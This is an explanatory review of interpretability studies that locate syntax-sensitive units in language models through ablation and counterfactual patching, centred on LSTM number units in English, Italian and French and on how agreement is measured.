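# Finding syntax-sensitive units in language models by intervention: from LSTM ablations to causal mediation analysis

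## Verb agreement as a test, and the ways to intervene on a unit

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word. To do this, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A unit is a single activation at one place in the model. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for the units that matter for grammar by overwriting the value of one unit, or of a chosen set, letting the model finish its computation, and checking whether the probabilities of two verb forms such as "is" and "are" have shifted.

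The work began with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling until about 2018, and moved on to transformers, which almost all current models use. Some of its methods come from neuroscience, where damage to a small area can reveal what the area does, and some come from the statistics of cause and effect. How much researchers can conclude about a unit from a changed verb depends on which number they count as a unit, what value they replace it with, and how they measure the change. These choices differ between studies.

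### The agreement test

Present-tense verbs in English are singular or plural to match their subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linguists call this number agreement. To test a model on this, a researcher gives it the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The test requires no special training and no question about grammar, because the model already outputs both probabilities.

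The plural noun "cabinets" makes the example hard. Linguists call it an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and can lead a speaker or a model to choose the wrong verb form. A model that had only learned to match the verb to the last noun would correctly choose "is" after "The key", but after "The key to the cabinets" it would choose "are" instead of "is". The sentence therefore distinguishes a model that tracks the subject from one that matches the verb to the nearest noun.

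The test in this form goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They drew about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. It erred in 0.83 percent of cases. This low error rate partly reflects how easy most sentences are, since a second network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in only 4.2 percent. The gap was much larger when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's, so that predicting the verb's number from the last noun always fails. On these sentences, the full LSTM erred in 6.5 percent of cases with a singular subject and 5.4 percent with a plural one, while the nouns-only network erred in 46.4 percent.

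That LSTM was trained on the right answers. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors, and a much larger model from Google erred on 28.5 percent of sentences with just one attractor. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network agreement, but by 2018 other groups had LSTM language models that came close to human performance on the task, and transformers have since done well on it too. Attractors remain the standard way to make the test hard. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) builds its test sentences around them, and notes that errors generally rise with the number of attractors in people as well as in models.

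Most later studies generate their sentences from templates instead of taking them from a corpus. One reason is that a noun and verb may have appeared together so often in training that a model can pair them without using grammar. Templates also make it easy to produce minimal pairs, which one of the two basic interventions depends on. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets".

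### LSTMs, transformers and the word "neuron"

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it updates its internal state, a fixed-size set of numbers that holds everything the network retains of the earlier words. Learned gates control what each unit keeps and what it overwrites. To predict the correct verb form, the network has to keep the grammatical number of "key" somewhere in this state while it reads "to the cabinets".

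A transformer keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer updates this vector, called the residual stream, by adding the output of its attention heads and then the output of an MLP block. The attention heads bring in information from other positions. The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and combines the results into a vector of the original length. Attention heads therefore have to move the information that "key" is singular from that word's position to the position where the model predicts the verb.

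"Neuron" means different things in these studies. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), it is a hidden unit of an LSTM, and the model has two layers of 650 units each. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), it is one component of the vector that a transformer layer produces for a given word. Finlayson and colleagues therefore count 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, where that vector has 768 components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) also studies components of the layer outputs but calls them units.

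More recent work on circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a behaviour, mostly uses "neuron" for an activation in the middle of the MLP block, just after the nonlinear function. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Their larger model, Pythia-1b, has 8,192 such neurons in each layer, while its residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide.

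The choice of what to count as a neuron changes results a good deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for small sets of components that could account for its agreement behaviour. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they counted activations inside the MLP block than when they counted components of the block's output. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each inner activation separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful features with individual activations. The components of the output have no comparable property. One study of a transformer could therefore report that agreement is spread thinly over many "neurons" while another reports that it sits in a few hundred, and both could be right. A result about an LSTM unit, which persists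 from word to word, is even less safe to apply to either kind of transformer neuron without a new experiment.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers observed units before they began intervening on them. Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of their LSTM's 50 units over invented sentence openings. One unit followed the number of the main subject through phrases like "The toys of the boys", then reset at the word "that" and followed the noun of the embedded clause. Such a plot shows what a unit's value correlates with, but not whether the unit influences the verb.

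Probes have the same limit. A probe is a classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's activations. If it can tell singular from plural subjects, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

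In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can recover information that a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects, so that subject number could not help distinguish the answers. Probes still recovered subject number from the LSTM-based networks with about 79 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was 79 to 82 percent for networks trained on ordinary mixed data. Much of the information probably came from the pretrained word vectors that all these networks started with. When other networks started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy was only 67 to 70 percent.

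The clearest demonstration for agreement itself concerns BERT, a transformer from Google that fills in blanked-out words. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that a simple linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at all 12 layers. They then trained a probe, removed the direction it relied on from the noun's vector, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. BERT then computed its prediction from the altered vector. The removal damaged agreement only at layer 8 or earlier. In the last layers, a probe could still read the noun's number just as well, but removing it no longer affected the verb, presumably because other positions had already received it.

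Probes can also err in the opposite direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. It found that replacing certain middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

### Ablation and counterfactual replacement

A unit might have a value of 0.9 on "The key to the cabinets" and −0.7 on "The keys to the cabinets", with an average of 0.2 over a large set of sentences.

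Ablation replaces the 0.9 with a value that does not depend on the sentence. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the unit's average, 0.2. Counterfactual replacement, often called activation patching, uses −0.7, the unit's value on the other sentence of the minimal pair. In all three cases the input stays the same, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the unit. If the probability of "is" falls, the change to the unit caused the fall, because nothing else was changed between the two runs. Vig and colleagues point out that a model can process the same sentence under any number of conditions, whereas in medicine we cannot observe how a patient who took one drug would have responded to another.

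Ablation measures how much agreement suffers without the information in a unit, while counterfactual replacement measures how far the unit can shift the model toward the other verb form when it carries the opposite information. The two results can differ. For example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an MLP neuron that raises plural verb forms and suppresses singular ones when its activation is positive, and does the reverse when its activation is negative. Setting such a neuron to zero only removes its effect, and the model may still reach the right verb by other routes. Giving it the value from the opposite sentence makes it favor the wrong form. In the invented example above, zero ablation changes the unit's activation by 0.9 and counterfactual replacement changes it by 1.6, so even if the effect were strictly proportional to the change, replacement would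 look almost twice as strong.

Another problem with zero ablation is that the unit may hardly ever take the value zero, and Arora and colleagues caution that setting it to zero can push the model into states outside its normal range. If a unit usually stays near 5 whether the subject is singular or plural, setting it to 0 could ruin the prediction even though the unit carried no information about number. Mean ablation would barely change that unit. Lakretz and colleagues used zero ablation on their LSTM, as did Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with mean ablation as a check. A counterfactual value is safer in one respect, because the model does produce it on a real input, but it requires a matching sentence, and the value would also reflect any difference between the two sentences besides number.

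Yao and colleagues use both mean ablation and counterfactual replacement. Vig and colleagues built a framework on counterfactual replacement, in which they compare the effect of changing the input (the total effect) with the effect of changing a single component (the indirect effect).

### Three ways to measure the change

Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" a probability of 0.03, with the rest going to other words. Accuracy measures only whether the correct form is more probable, which it is here. The probability ratio is 0.12 / 0.03 = 4, and the difference in log probability is ln 0.12 − ln 0.03 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The table adds two invented interventions, one on unit A and one on unit B.

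| | p("is") | p("are") | Correct? | Ratio | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.12 | 0.03 | yes | 4 | 1.39 |
| Unit A changed | 0.08 | 0.04 | yes | 2 | 0.69 |
| Unit B changed | 0.05 | 0.06 | no | 0.83 | −0.18 |

Changing unit A halves the log difference but doesn't change accuracy, so a study that counted only correct answers would report no effect for this unit on this sentence. Accuracy can also overstate a unit's effect. When the two verb forms start out almost equally probable, a tiny shift is enough to flip the preferred one, which counts as a full error even though the unit has very little effect.

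Researchers also apply these measures differently. Lakretz and colleagues score each sentence separately, so a model that always favours the singular gets 50 percent on a balanced set. Yao and colleagues count a minimal pair as correct only if the model gets both halves right, so the same model would score zero. Early in training, all the Pythia models in their study did favour the singular whatever the subject. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole sentences, one grammatical and one not, instead of the two verb forms alone.

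How to read a ratio depends on which form goes on top. Finlayson and colleagues divide the probability of the wrong form by that of the right one in their basic measure, so the 4 in the table would appear as 0.25, and a value above 1 would mean an error. Averages of ratios are also sensitive to extremes. If one sentence has a ratio of 4 and another a ratio of 1,000, the mean is 502, which is far from both. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 63. Arora and colleagues use the difference in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. For two words after the same text, this equals the difference in log probability, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both.

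Accuracy and margin can move in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found 99.0 percent accuracy at step 2,000 but only 94.8 percent at the end. Over the same period, the average log difference rose from 3.21 to 3.48, so the correct form went from about 25 times as probable as the wrong one to about 32 times. All the errors at the end were on sentences with an attractor.

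## Switching off single units in an LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues applied zero ablation to each of the 1,300 units in an LSTM language model, one at a time, and recorded how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Two units had unusually large effects. Without one of them, the model did little better than guessing on many sentences in which a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb. Without the other, it failed in the same way on singular subjects with a plural noun in between. They then worked out how the two units hold the subject's number while the model reads the intervening words, and proposed that a third unit controls when they do so. The ablation results directly support the claim about the two number units, while the evidence for the third unit's role comes mainly from its activity and connection weights.

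### The model and the test sentences

The model was an English LSTM that Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had trained for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. It turns each word into a vector of 650 numbers, passes the vector through two layers of 650 LSTM units each, and computes a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 50,000. Units 1 to 650 are in the first layer, and units 651 to 1,300 are in the second, which feeds the output. The model was trained only to predict the next word, on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. The best English models trained this way had a perplexity of about 52, which means their predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 52 equally likely words.

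Gulordava and colleagues re-examined the conclusion of Linzen and colleagues that next-word prediction is not enough to teach a network agreement. On Linzen's test sentences, their model did far better than the Google model, and almost as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained on the right answers. They also tested it on nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", made by replacing every content word in a sentence with a random word of the same grammatical form. Average accuracy in English fell only from 81.0 to 74.1 percent, so the models were not simply pairing nouns with the verbs that usually accompany them. The English test had only 41 original sentences.

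For the ablations, Lakretz and colleagues mostly used sentences built from templates. In the simplest template the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The boy greets the guy". Others put one adverb, two adverbs, or two adverbs joined by "and" between subject and verb. The hardest ones insert a prepositional phrase there: "near Pat", "near the car", or "near the car" followed by an adverb. The words came from short lists, including 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs. Each combination of template, subject number and attractor number was a condition. There were 18 conditions with 600 sentences each, or 10,800 sentences in all. Before each test sentence the model read several unrelated ones, so that it did not start from a blank state.

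The paper describes ablation as fixing a unit's activation to zero, while the *Supplementary Material* describes it as setting all the weights into and out of the unit to zero. The two have the same effect on the rest of the network, because a unit without outgoing weights contributes nothing, whatever its activation. The unit is missing for the whole sentence, so ablation removes both its direct effect on the verb and its effect on other units at every earlier word. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the unit matters at some word before the verb, but not which word.

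### Two units out of 1,300

The table gives accuracy in percent for the intact model and for the model with either unit 776 or unit 988 switched off. A dash marks a drop of less than 10 percent.

| Sentence type | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
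| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boys near the cars kindly greet | 99.8 | – | – |
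| Linzen's corpus sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Ablating unit 776 cut accuracy on 600 sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92 to 48 percent, but made little difference in any condition with a singular subject. Unit 988 showed the opposite pattern, and ablating it cut accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit, 988 the singular unit, and both long-range number units. General disruption to the network probably doesn't explain these results, since it would likely have hurt both kinds of subject. Ablating other units did not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to around 50 percent.

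Even the intact model did worse on a singular subject with a plural attractor than on the reverse. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is because the plural verb form in English is more frequent, since it is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". A model with no other information would therefore tend to predict it.

The two units also help in sentences without attractors. Ablation lowered accuracy to about 80 percent when three words without any noun, such as "openly and deliberately", separated subject and verb. Ablating the plural unit also lowered accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the cars greet", where a model that followed the last noun would choose the right verb. Adding an adverb to that sentence increases the distance between subject and verb, yet the ablation then reduced accuracy by less than 10 percent, which fits less well with the other results.

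Ablating any single unit did not impair accuracy on the three easiest templates, which have at most two adverbs in a row between subject and verb. The number units may still play a part there, because accuracy can stay near 100 percent while the margin between "greets" and "greet" shrinks. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, measured that margin with gradients and found that the same two units matter for both singular and plural subjects, even when the verb directly follows the subject. They also question whether zero is a neutral value for these units.

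On the corpus sentences from Linzen and colleagues, only switching off the plural unit had a large effect, lowering accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent. Lakretz and colleagues take the singular unit's lack of effect as a reason to use controlled sentences, since a corpus mixes many conditions and a unit that matters in only some of them can go unnoticed. The mix also affects the size of the plural unit's effect. Gulordava and colleagues, who prepared this version of the corpus, sampled 2,000 sentences with zero, one and two attractors but kept all 1,329 with three and all 347 with four. Hard sentences are therefore much more common in this corpus than in ordinary Wikipedia text, where switching off the plural unit would probably lower accuracy less.

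Removing units one at a time can also miss some that matter, because if two units carry the same information, the model can lose either one without much harm. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched the same model for sets of units and found units 776 and 988 again, along with others that Lakretz and colleagues had not reported.

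Lakretz and colleagues replicated the main findings in models with the same design but different random starting weights, and in variants with different training settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) later found similarly small sets of units in 20 Italian models. The unit numbers apply only to this particular model, because the function ends up in different units after each training run.

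### How the gates hold a number in place

An LSTM unit has two values after each word: a cell value c, which is its memory, and an output h, which is all that the other units and the output layer receive from it. Three gates between 0 and 1 control these values. The input gate i sets how much new information enters the cell, the forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value stays, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell value the unit passes on. For a single unit at word t, the definition in PyTorch, the software library in which Gulordava and colleagues built the model, comes to this:

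gate = σ(w · xₜ + u · hₜ₋₁ + b)

gₜ = tanh(w · xₜ + u · hₜ₋₁ + b)

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The first line applies to each of the three gates. In the second layer, xₜ is the first layer's output for the current word, and hₜ₋₁ lists the outputs of all 650 units in the second layer after the previous word. Each gate has its own learned weights w and u and constant b, as does the candidate value gₜ. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(4) is 0.98 and σ(−4) is 0.02. Tanh gives a number between −1 and 1.

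In the sentence "The boy near the very old cars greets", the singular unit's forget gate should be close to 0 at "boy", which clears the cell's previous value, and its input gate should be close to 1, which lets the new value in. Suppose the cell value is then −1 (the real unit also uses negative values for the singular). Over the next five words the input gate should be 0, so the second term of the cell equation disappears and each word only multiplies the stored value by the forget gate. The table shows what remains after each word for forget gate values of 0.98 and 0.5.

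| Forget gate | near | the | very | old | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.98 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

With 0.98, about 90 percent of the value remains when the model predicts the verb, compared with only about 3 percent with 0.5.

After "cars", the output gate should open. If its value is 1, the unit's output is tanh(−0.90), or about −0.72, in the first case and −0.03 in the second. Suppose the unit has a weight of −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet". An output of −0.72 then adds 1.44 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.44 from the score of "greet". This shifts the difference between the two scores by 2.87 (calculated from unrounded values), making "greets" about 18 times as probable relative to "greet" as it would be without the unit. With an output of −0.03, the factor is only about 1.13.

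To preserve the subject's number, the cell needs both a high forget gate and an input gate that opens at the first noun but stays closed at later ones. If the input gate were fully open at "cars" and the new value were 0.9, the cell would end up at −0.904 + 0.9 = −0.004, and the attractor would have erased the subject's number.

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the actual gate and cell values of both units, averaged over all the sentences in each condition with a phrase like "near the cars". The plots closely match this scheme. The singular unit's input gate opens when the subject is singular and the plural unit's when it is plural, which agrees with the ablations, where each unit mattered for only one kind of subject. The cell values then stay stable across the attractor.

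The only departure from the scheme is at the word right after the subject, where the input gate does not close completely. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the second noun determines the verb's number, so if the gate closed right after "boy", the network would keep the wrong number.

Both units store their number as a negative value, so a negative weight from either unit to a verb form in the output layer raises that form's probability. In both units, the weights to singular verb forms form one group and the weights to plural forms another, with the signs that this negative code requires. Lakretz and colleagues found no such separation in two arbitrary units, 651 and 1,300.

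### Ten units that follow the last noun

If the model still gets the easy sentences right after losing any single unit, it must store the subject's number in more than one place. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell values of all units except 776 and 988, recorded when the model reads the subject. They then applied the classifier at every later word, using only sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets", where the two nouns differ in number. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when the classifier separates singular from plural perfectly, 0.5 when it guesses, and 0 when it separates them perfectly but with the labels swapped.

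The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to zero around "cars". A score of zero means that the network's activity still clearly encoded a grammatical number, but now that of "cars". If the information had merely faded, the score would have fallen to 0.5. Classifiers trained on unit 776 or unit 988 alone kept a high score throughout.

Lakretz and colleagues then identified ten units in the second layer that behave this way, which they call short-range number units. Like the long-range units, each has output weights that separate singular from plural verb forms. A classifier can predict the subject's number from each unit with an AUC above 0.9 while the model processes the subject, and each unit switches when another noun arrives. These units are enough for "The boy probably greets", where the last noun is the subject, but they favour the wrong verb form in "The boy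 near the cars greets".

To test whether the model uses these ten units, Lakretz and colleagues ablated them together, and in a second experiment ablated them along with the two long-range units. Removing any ten or twelve units might do some damage, so they also ablated 1,000 random sets of the same size for comparison. In each of the easy tasks, fewer than 1 percent of the random sets lowered accuracy as much as the number units did (p < 0.01).

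This result is evidence that the model depends on these units. However, the p-value only ranks the drop in accuracy against the drops from random sets and does not give its size. On sentences where the intact model is almost always right, most random sets may hardly lower accuracy, so even a modest drop would stand out. The random sets are also a fairly weak control, because the ten units have output weights that separate the two verb forms and most randomly chosen units probably do not. Random sets with equally strong connections to the verbs would have been a stricter control.

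The short-range units may also explain some of the intact model's errors. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always favour the right verb form, even on sentences where the model as a whole predicts the wrong one. They suggest that the short-range units, which by then carry the attractor's number, sometimes outweigh the long-range units. They did not test this, but one could do so by ablating only the ten short-range units on sentences with an attractor. If the suggestion is right, accuracy should go up.

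Without the long-range unit 776, the model was still right in 48.0 percent of cases like "The boys near the car greet". If only the short-range units had influenced the verb, the model would have followed the attractor and been wrong nearly every time, so some information about the subject must still have reached the verb. This information may have come partly from the singular unit, which stores a value for "boy" but not for "boys", so the absence of a value also distinguishes the two.

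### Unit 1150 and the control of the gates

In all the template sentences, the subject is the first noun. A model could therefore do well on them by storing the number of the first noun and using it at the next verb. Other researchers had already suggested that LSTMs rely on shortcuts of this kind. Whether the number units take part in syntactic processing depends on what opens and closes their gates, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure and could control those gates.

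They measured structure by syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In their example "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers", inside a phrase within the subject, and drops to 2 at "are", where the subject is complete. Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so a unit that merely counted words could appear to track syntax. To prevent this, they generated many sentences and selected words so that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) was equally common. This left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.

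Lakretz and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict depth from the activity of all the units. It explained 85 percent of the variation in depth on held-out sentences. Most units had small weights. They called a unit a syntax unit if its weight was more than three standard deviations from the mean, a distance of about 0.24 in either direction.

Since this regression is only a probe, Lakretz and colleagues also ablated the syntax units as a group and again compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. The p-values for the five tests with intervening nouns were as follows.

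| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | below 0.001 |
| The boys near the car greet | 0.052 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 0.011 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 0.034 |
| Linzen's corpus sentences | 0.024 |

A p-value of 0.052 means that about 52 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage as the syntax units. All five results are in the same direction, but the evidence is much weaker than for the number units. Running five tests calls for a stricter threshold on each one. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01, and only the first result passes. The group result also does not show which syntax units caused the damage.

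Unit 1150, which had one of the largest weights in the regression, attracted attention because its activity was easy to interpret. Its cell value rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly right afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues found this pattern when two adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or a relative clause with its own verb came before the main verb, and in a longer sentence with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. In the sentences with relative clauses, the value dropped only after the main verb, so the unit does not simply switch off at the next verb. Lakretz and colleagues found no easily interpretable pattern in the other syntax units.

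They then examined the learned weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the number units, scaled by how active the sending unit becomes. The table compares these with the weights from other units to the same gates. Each entry is a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average weight.

| Receiving unit | Weight to forget gate | Weight to input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
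| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

Values beyond 3 in either direction count as outliers, so these are extreme. Their signs are also right for storing the subject's number. Unit 1150 is positive while the model processes the words between subject and verb. Its positive weights then push the forget gates towards 1 and its negative weights push the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored and take in nothing new. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, both effects reverse, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

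While they store a number, the two number units also push each other's gates towards closing, because the weights between them are positive but their activity is negative. Lakretz and colleagues interpret this as mutual inhibition, which would help the model settle on either singular or plural.

The account of unit 1150 is coherent, and it is the main basis for the paper's conclusion that superficial shortcuts cannot fully explain agreement in this model. But it relies on the unit's activity and the size of its weights. A large weight shows that unit 1150 can strongly affect a gate. Each gate also receives input from the first layer and from hundreds of other units in the second, and together these might keep the gate at about the same value without unit 1150.

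The single ablations give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Of all 1,300 units ablated, including 1150, only 776 and 988 had an exceptional effect. If unit 1150 alone kept the gates of both number units set correctly, ablating it should have damaged agreement for both singular and plural subjects. By contrast, single ablations in a French LSTM did reveal a unit that Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) interpret as tracking syntax in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*.

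A direct test would cut only the connections from unit 1150 to the four gates and leave its other connections in place. If unit 1150 controls the gates, this cut should cause the input gates to open at "cars" in "The boy near the cars greets", and the stored number of "boy" should fade or change before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues did not run this experiment.

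## Nested clauses, Italian and French: further ablation studies of LSTMs

If an LSTM stores the subject's number in only one or two units, it should have trouble storing the numbers of two subjects at once. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues used this idea to make a prediction about a particular type of sentence, which they tested on an LSTM and 61 Italian speakers. The model failed where they expected it to. People also found these sentences hard, but did better than the model. Later experiments found a similar failure in transformers, which have no LSTM units, so the failure alone does not identify the mechanism.

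### Number and gender units in Italian and French

The Italian model comes from Gulordava and colleagues and has the same design as their English one. Lakretz and colleagues again set each unit to zero in turn and tested the model on sentences like "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("The boy next to the woman knows"). Unit 815 had the largest effect. Without it, accuracy fell from 94 to 75 percent on plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98 to 95 percent on singular subjects with a plural one. Unlike in English, no single ablation brought accuracy down to chance.

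They then trained 19 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. In each of the 20 models, they ranked the units by their individual effects and ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. On plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance when they ablated two units and to about 10 percent as they ablated more, so the models chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten. Accuracy fell less on singular subjects with a plural attractor. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that these models treat the singular as a default and use their long-range units mainly to signal a plural.

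Unit 815 nevertheless stores both singular and plural, with a negative cell value for singular and a positive one for plural, whereas the English model had a separate unit for each. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit held the subject's number across the attractor. Seven of these models used positive and negative values in the same way as unit 815. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that LSTMs tend to concentrate storage in this way because each gate acts directly on the memory of a single unit.

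Italian adjectives also agree in gender, as in "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), where "basso" is masculine to match "ragazzo". When the two nouns differed in gender, ablating three units lowered average accuracy to 56 percent for masculine subjects and 52 percent for feminine ones. In the Gulordava model, unit 1100 mattered most for gender, while different units mattered most for number.

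Sukumaran and colleagues trained eight French LSTMs on Wikipedia and looked for gender units in them. The models had to choose between forms such as "bleue" and "bleu" after "la robe avec le sac est" ("the dress with the bag is"), or between the participles "tombée" and "tombé" ("fallen"). The researchers varied the gender and number of both nouns and placed up to 11 words between the first noun and the word that agrees with it. In each model, only one to five of the 1,300 units had a significant effect. In some sentences with an attractor of the other gender, removing one of these units lowered accuracy by more than 40 percent.

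In the model they examined most closely, unit 1098 affected gender agreement for singular and plural nouns, while unit 870 affected it only for plural nouns. This may be partly because the French singular articles "la" and "le" show a noun's gender but the plural "les" does not, so with plural nouns the model has to rely on the noun itself. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, had found that plurals were harder. With an attractor of the same number but the other gender, their LSTMs chose the right adjective in 91 percent of singular cases and 86 percent of plural ones.

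The ablations harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. The units may still encode both genders, because a model that defaults to the masculine when it lacks information would still get masculine nouns right after the ablation. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) found a masculine bias in how both language models and French speakers learn the gender of new nouns. The Italian LSTMs, however, showed no default gender.

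It is still unclear whether the French gender units also store number. The two forms in each test pair differ only in gender ("bleue" and "bleu", or "bleues" and "bleus"), so the ablations could not reveal an effect on number. Unit 870 must be sensitive to number in some way, because it matters only for plural nouns, but that is not evidence that the model uses it to choose plural verbs.

### Two subjects at once

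The sentence "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters" contains two dependencies, or links between a subject and its verb. The embedded one, "farmer" to "watches", lies entirely inside the main one, "boys" to "know". The table shows what the two kinds of number unit should hold after each important word, if they work as the ablations and activity plots suggest.

| Word just read | Long-range units | Short-range units | Next verb |
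|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural (boys) | plural (boys) | |
| farmer | plural (boys) | singular (farmer) | |
| fathers | plural (boys) | plural (fathers) | "watches" needs a singular |
| watches | plural (boys) | singular (watches) | "know" needs a plural |

The long-range units still hold the number of "boys" when the model reaches "farmer". Their input gates are closed, which normally protects the stored number from attractors but here also keeps out the number of a real subject. The short-range units pick up the number of "farmer" but lose it at "fathers". Both kinds of unit therefore favour the wrong form, "watch", when the model predicts the embedded verb. The long-range units still hold the right number for "know".

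Performance on the embedded dependency should therefore suffer, although only three words separate its subject and verb, compared with seven for the main one. If agreement simply got harder with distance, performance on the main dependency would suffer more.

Two changes to the sentence should make it easier. The first is to remove "near the fathers", so that the short-range units still hold the number of "farmer" at the embedded verb and can partly make up for the long-range units. The second is to put the dependencies one after the other, as in "The boys say that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters". The long-range units can then drop the number of "boys" after "say" and store that of "farmer".

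Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian model on successive and nested dependencies, each with a short or long embedded dependency, using 4,096 sentences for each of the four combinations. As predicted, unit 815's activity in successive sentences returned to around zero after the first verb and then encoded the number of the second subject, while in nested sentences it encoded the number of the main subject until the main verb. The unit with the second-largest effect also tracked only the main subject, but less reliably.

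As predicted, the model made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it was better than chance on the main verb in both versions. It made relatively many errors on the embedded verb when the dependency was short, though it still beat chance. When that dependency was long, it usually chose the wrong verb form, the one that matched the main subject. If it had merely forgotten the embedded subject, it might have guessed and been right about half the time.

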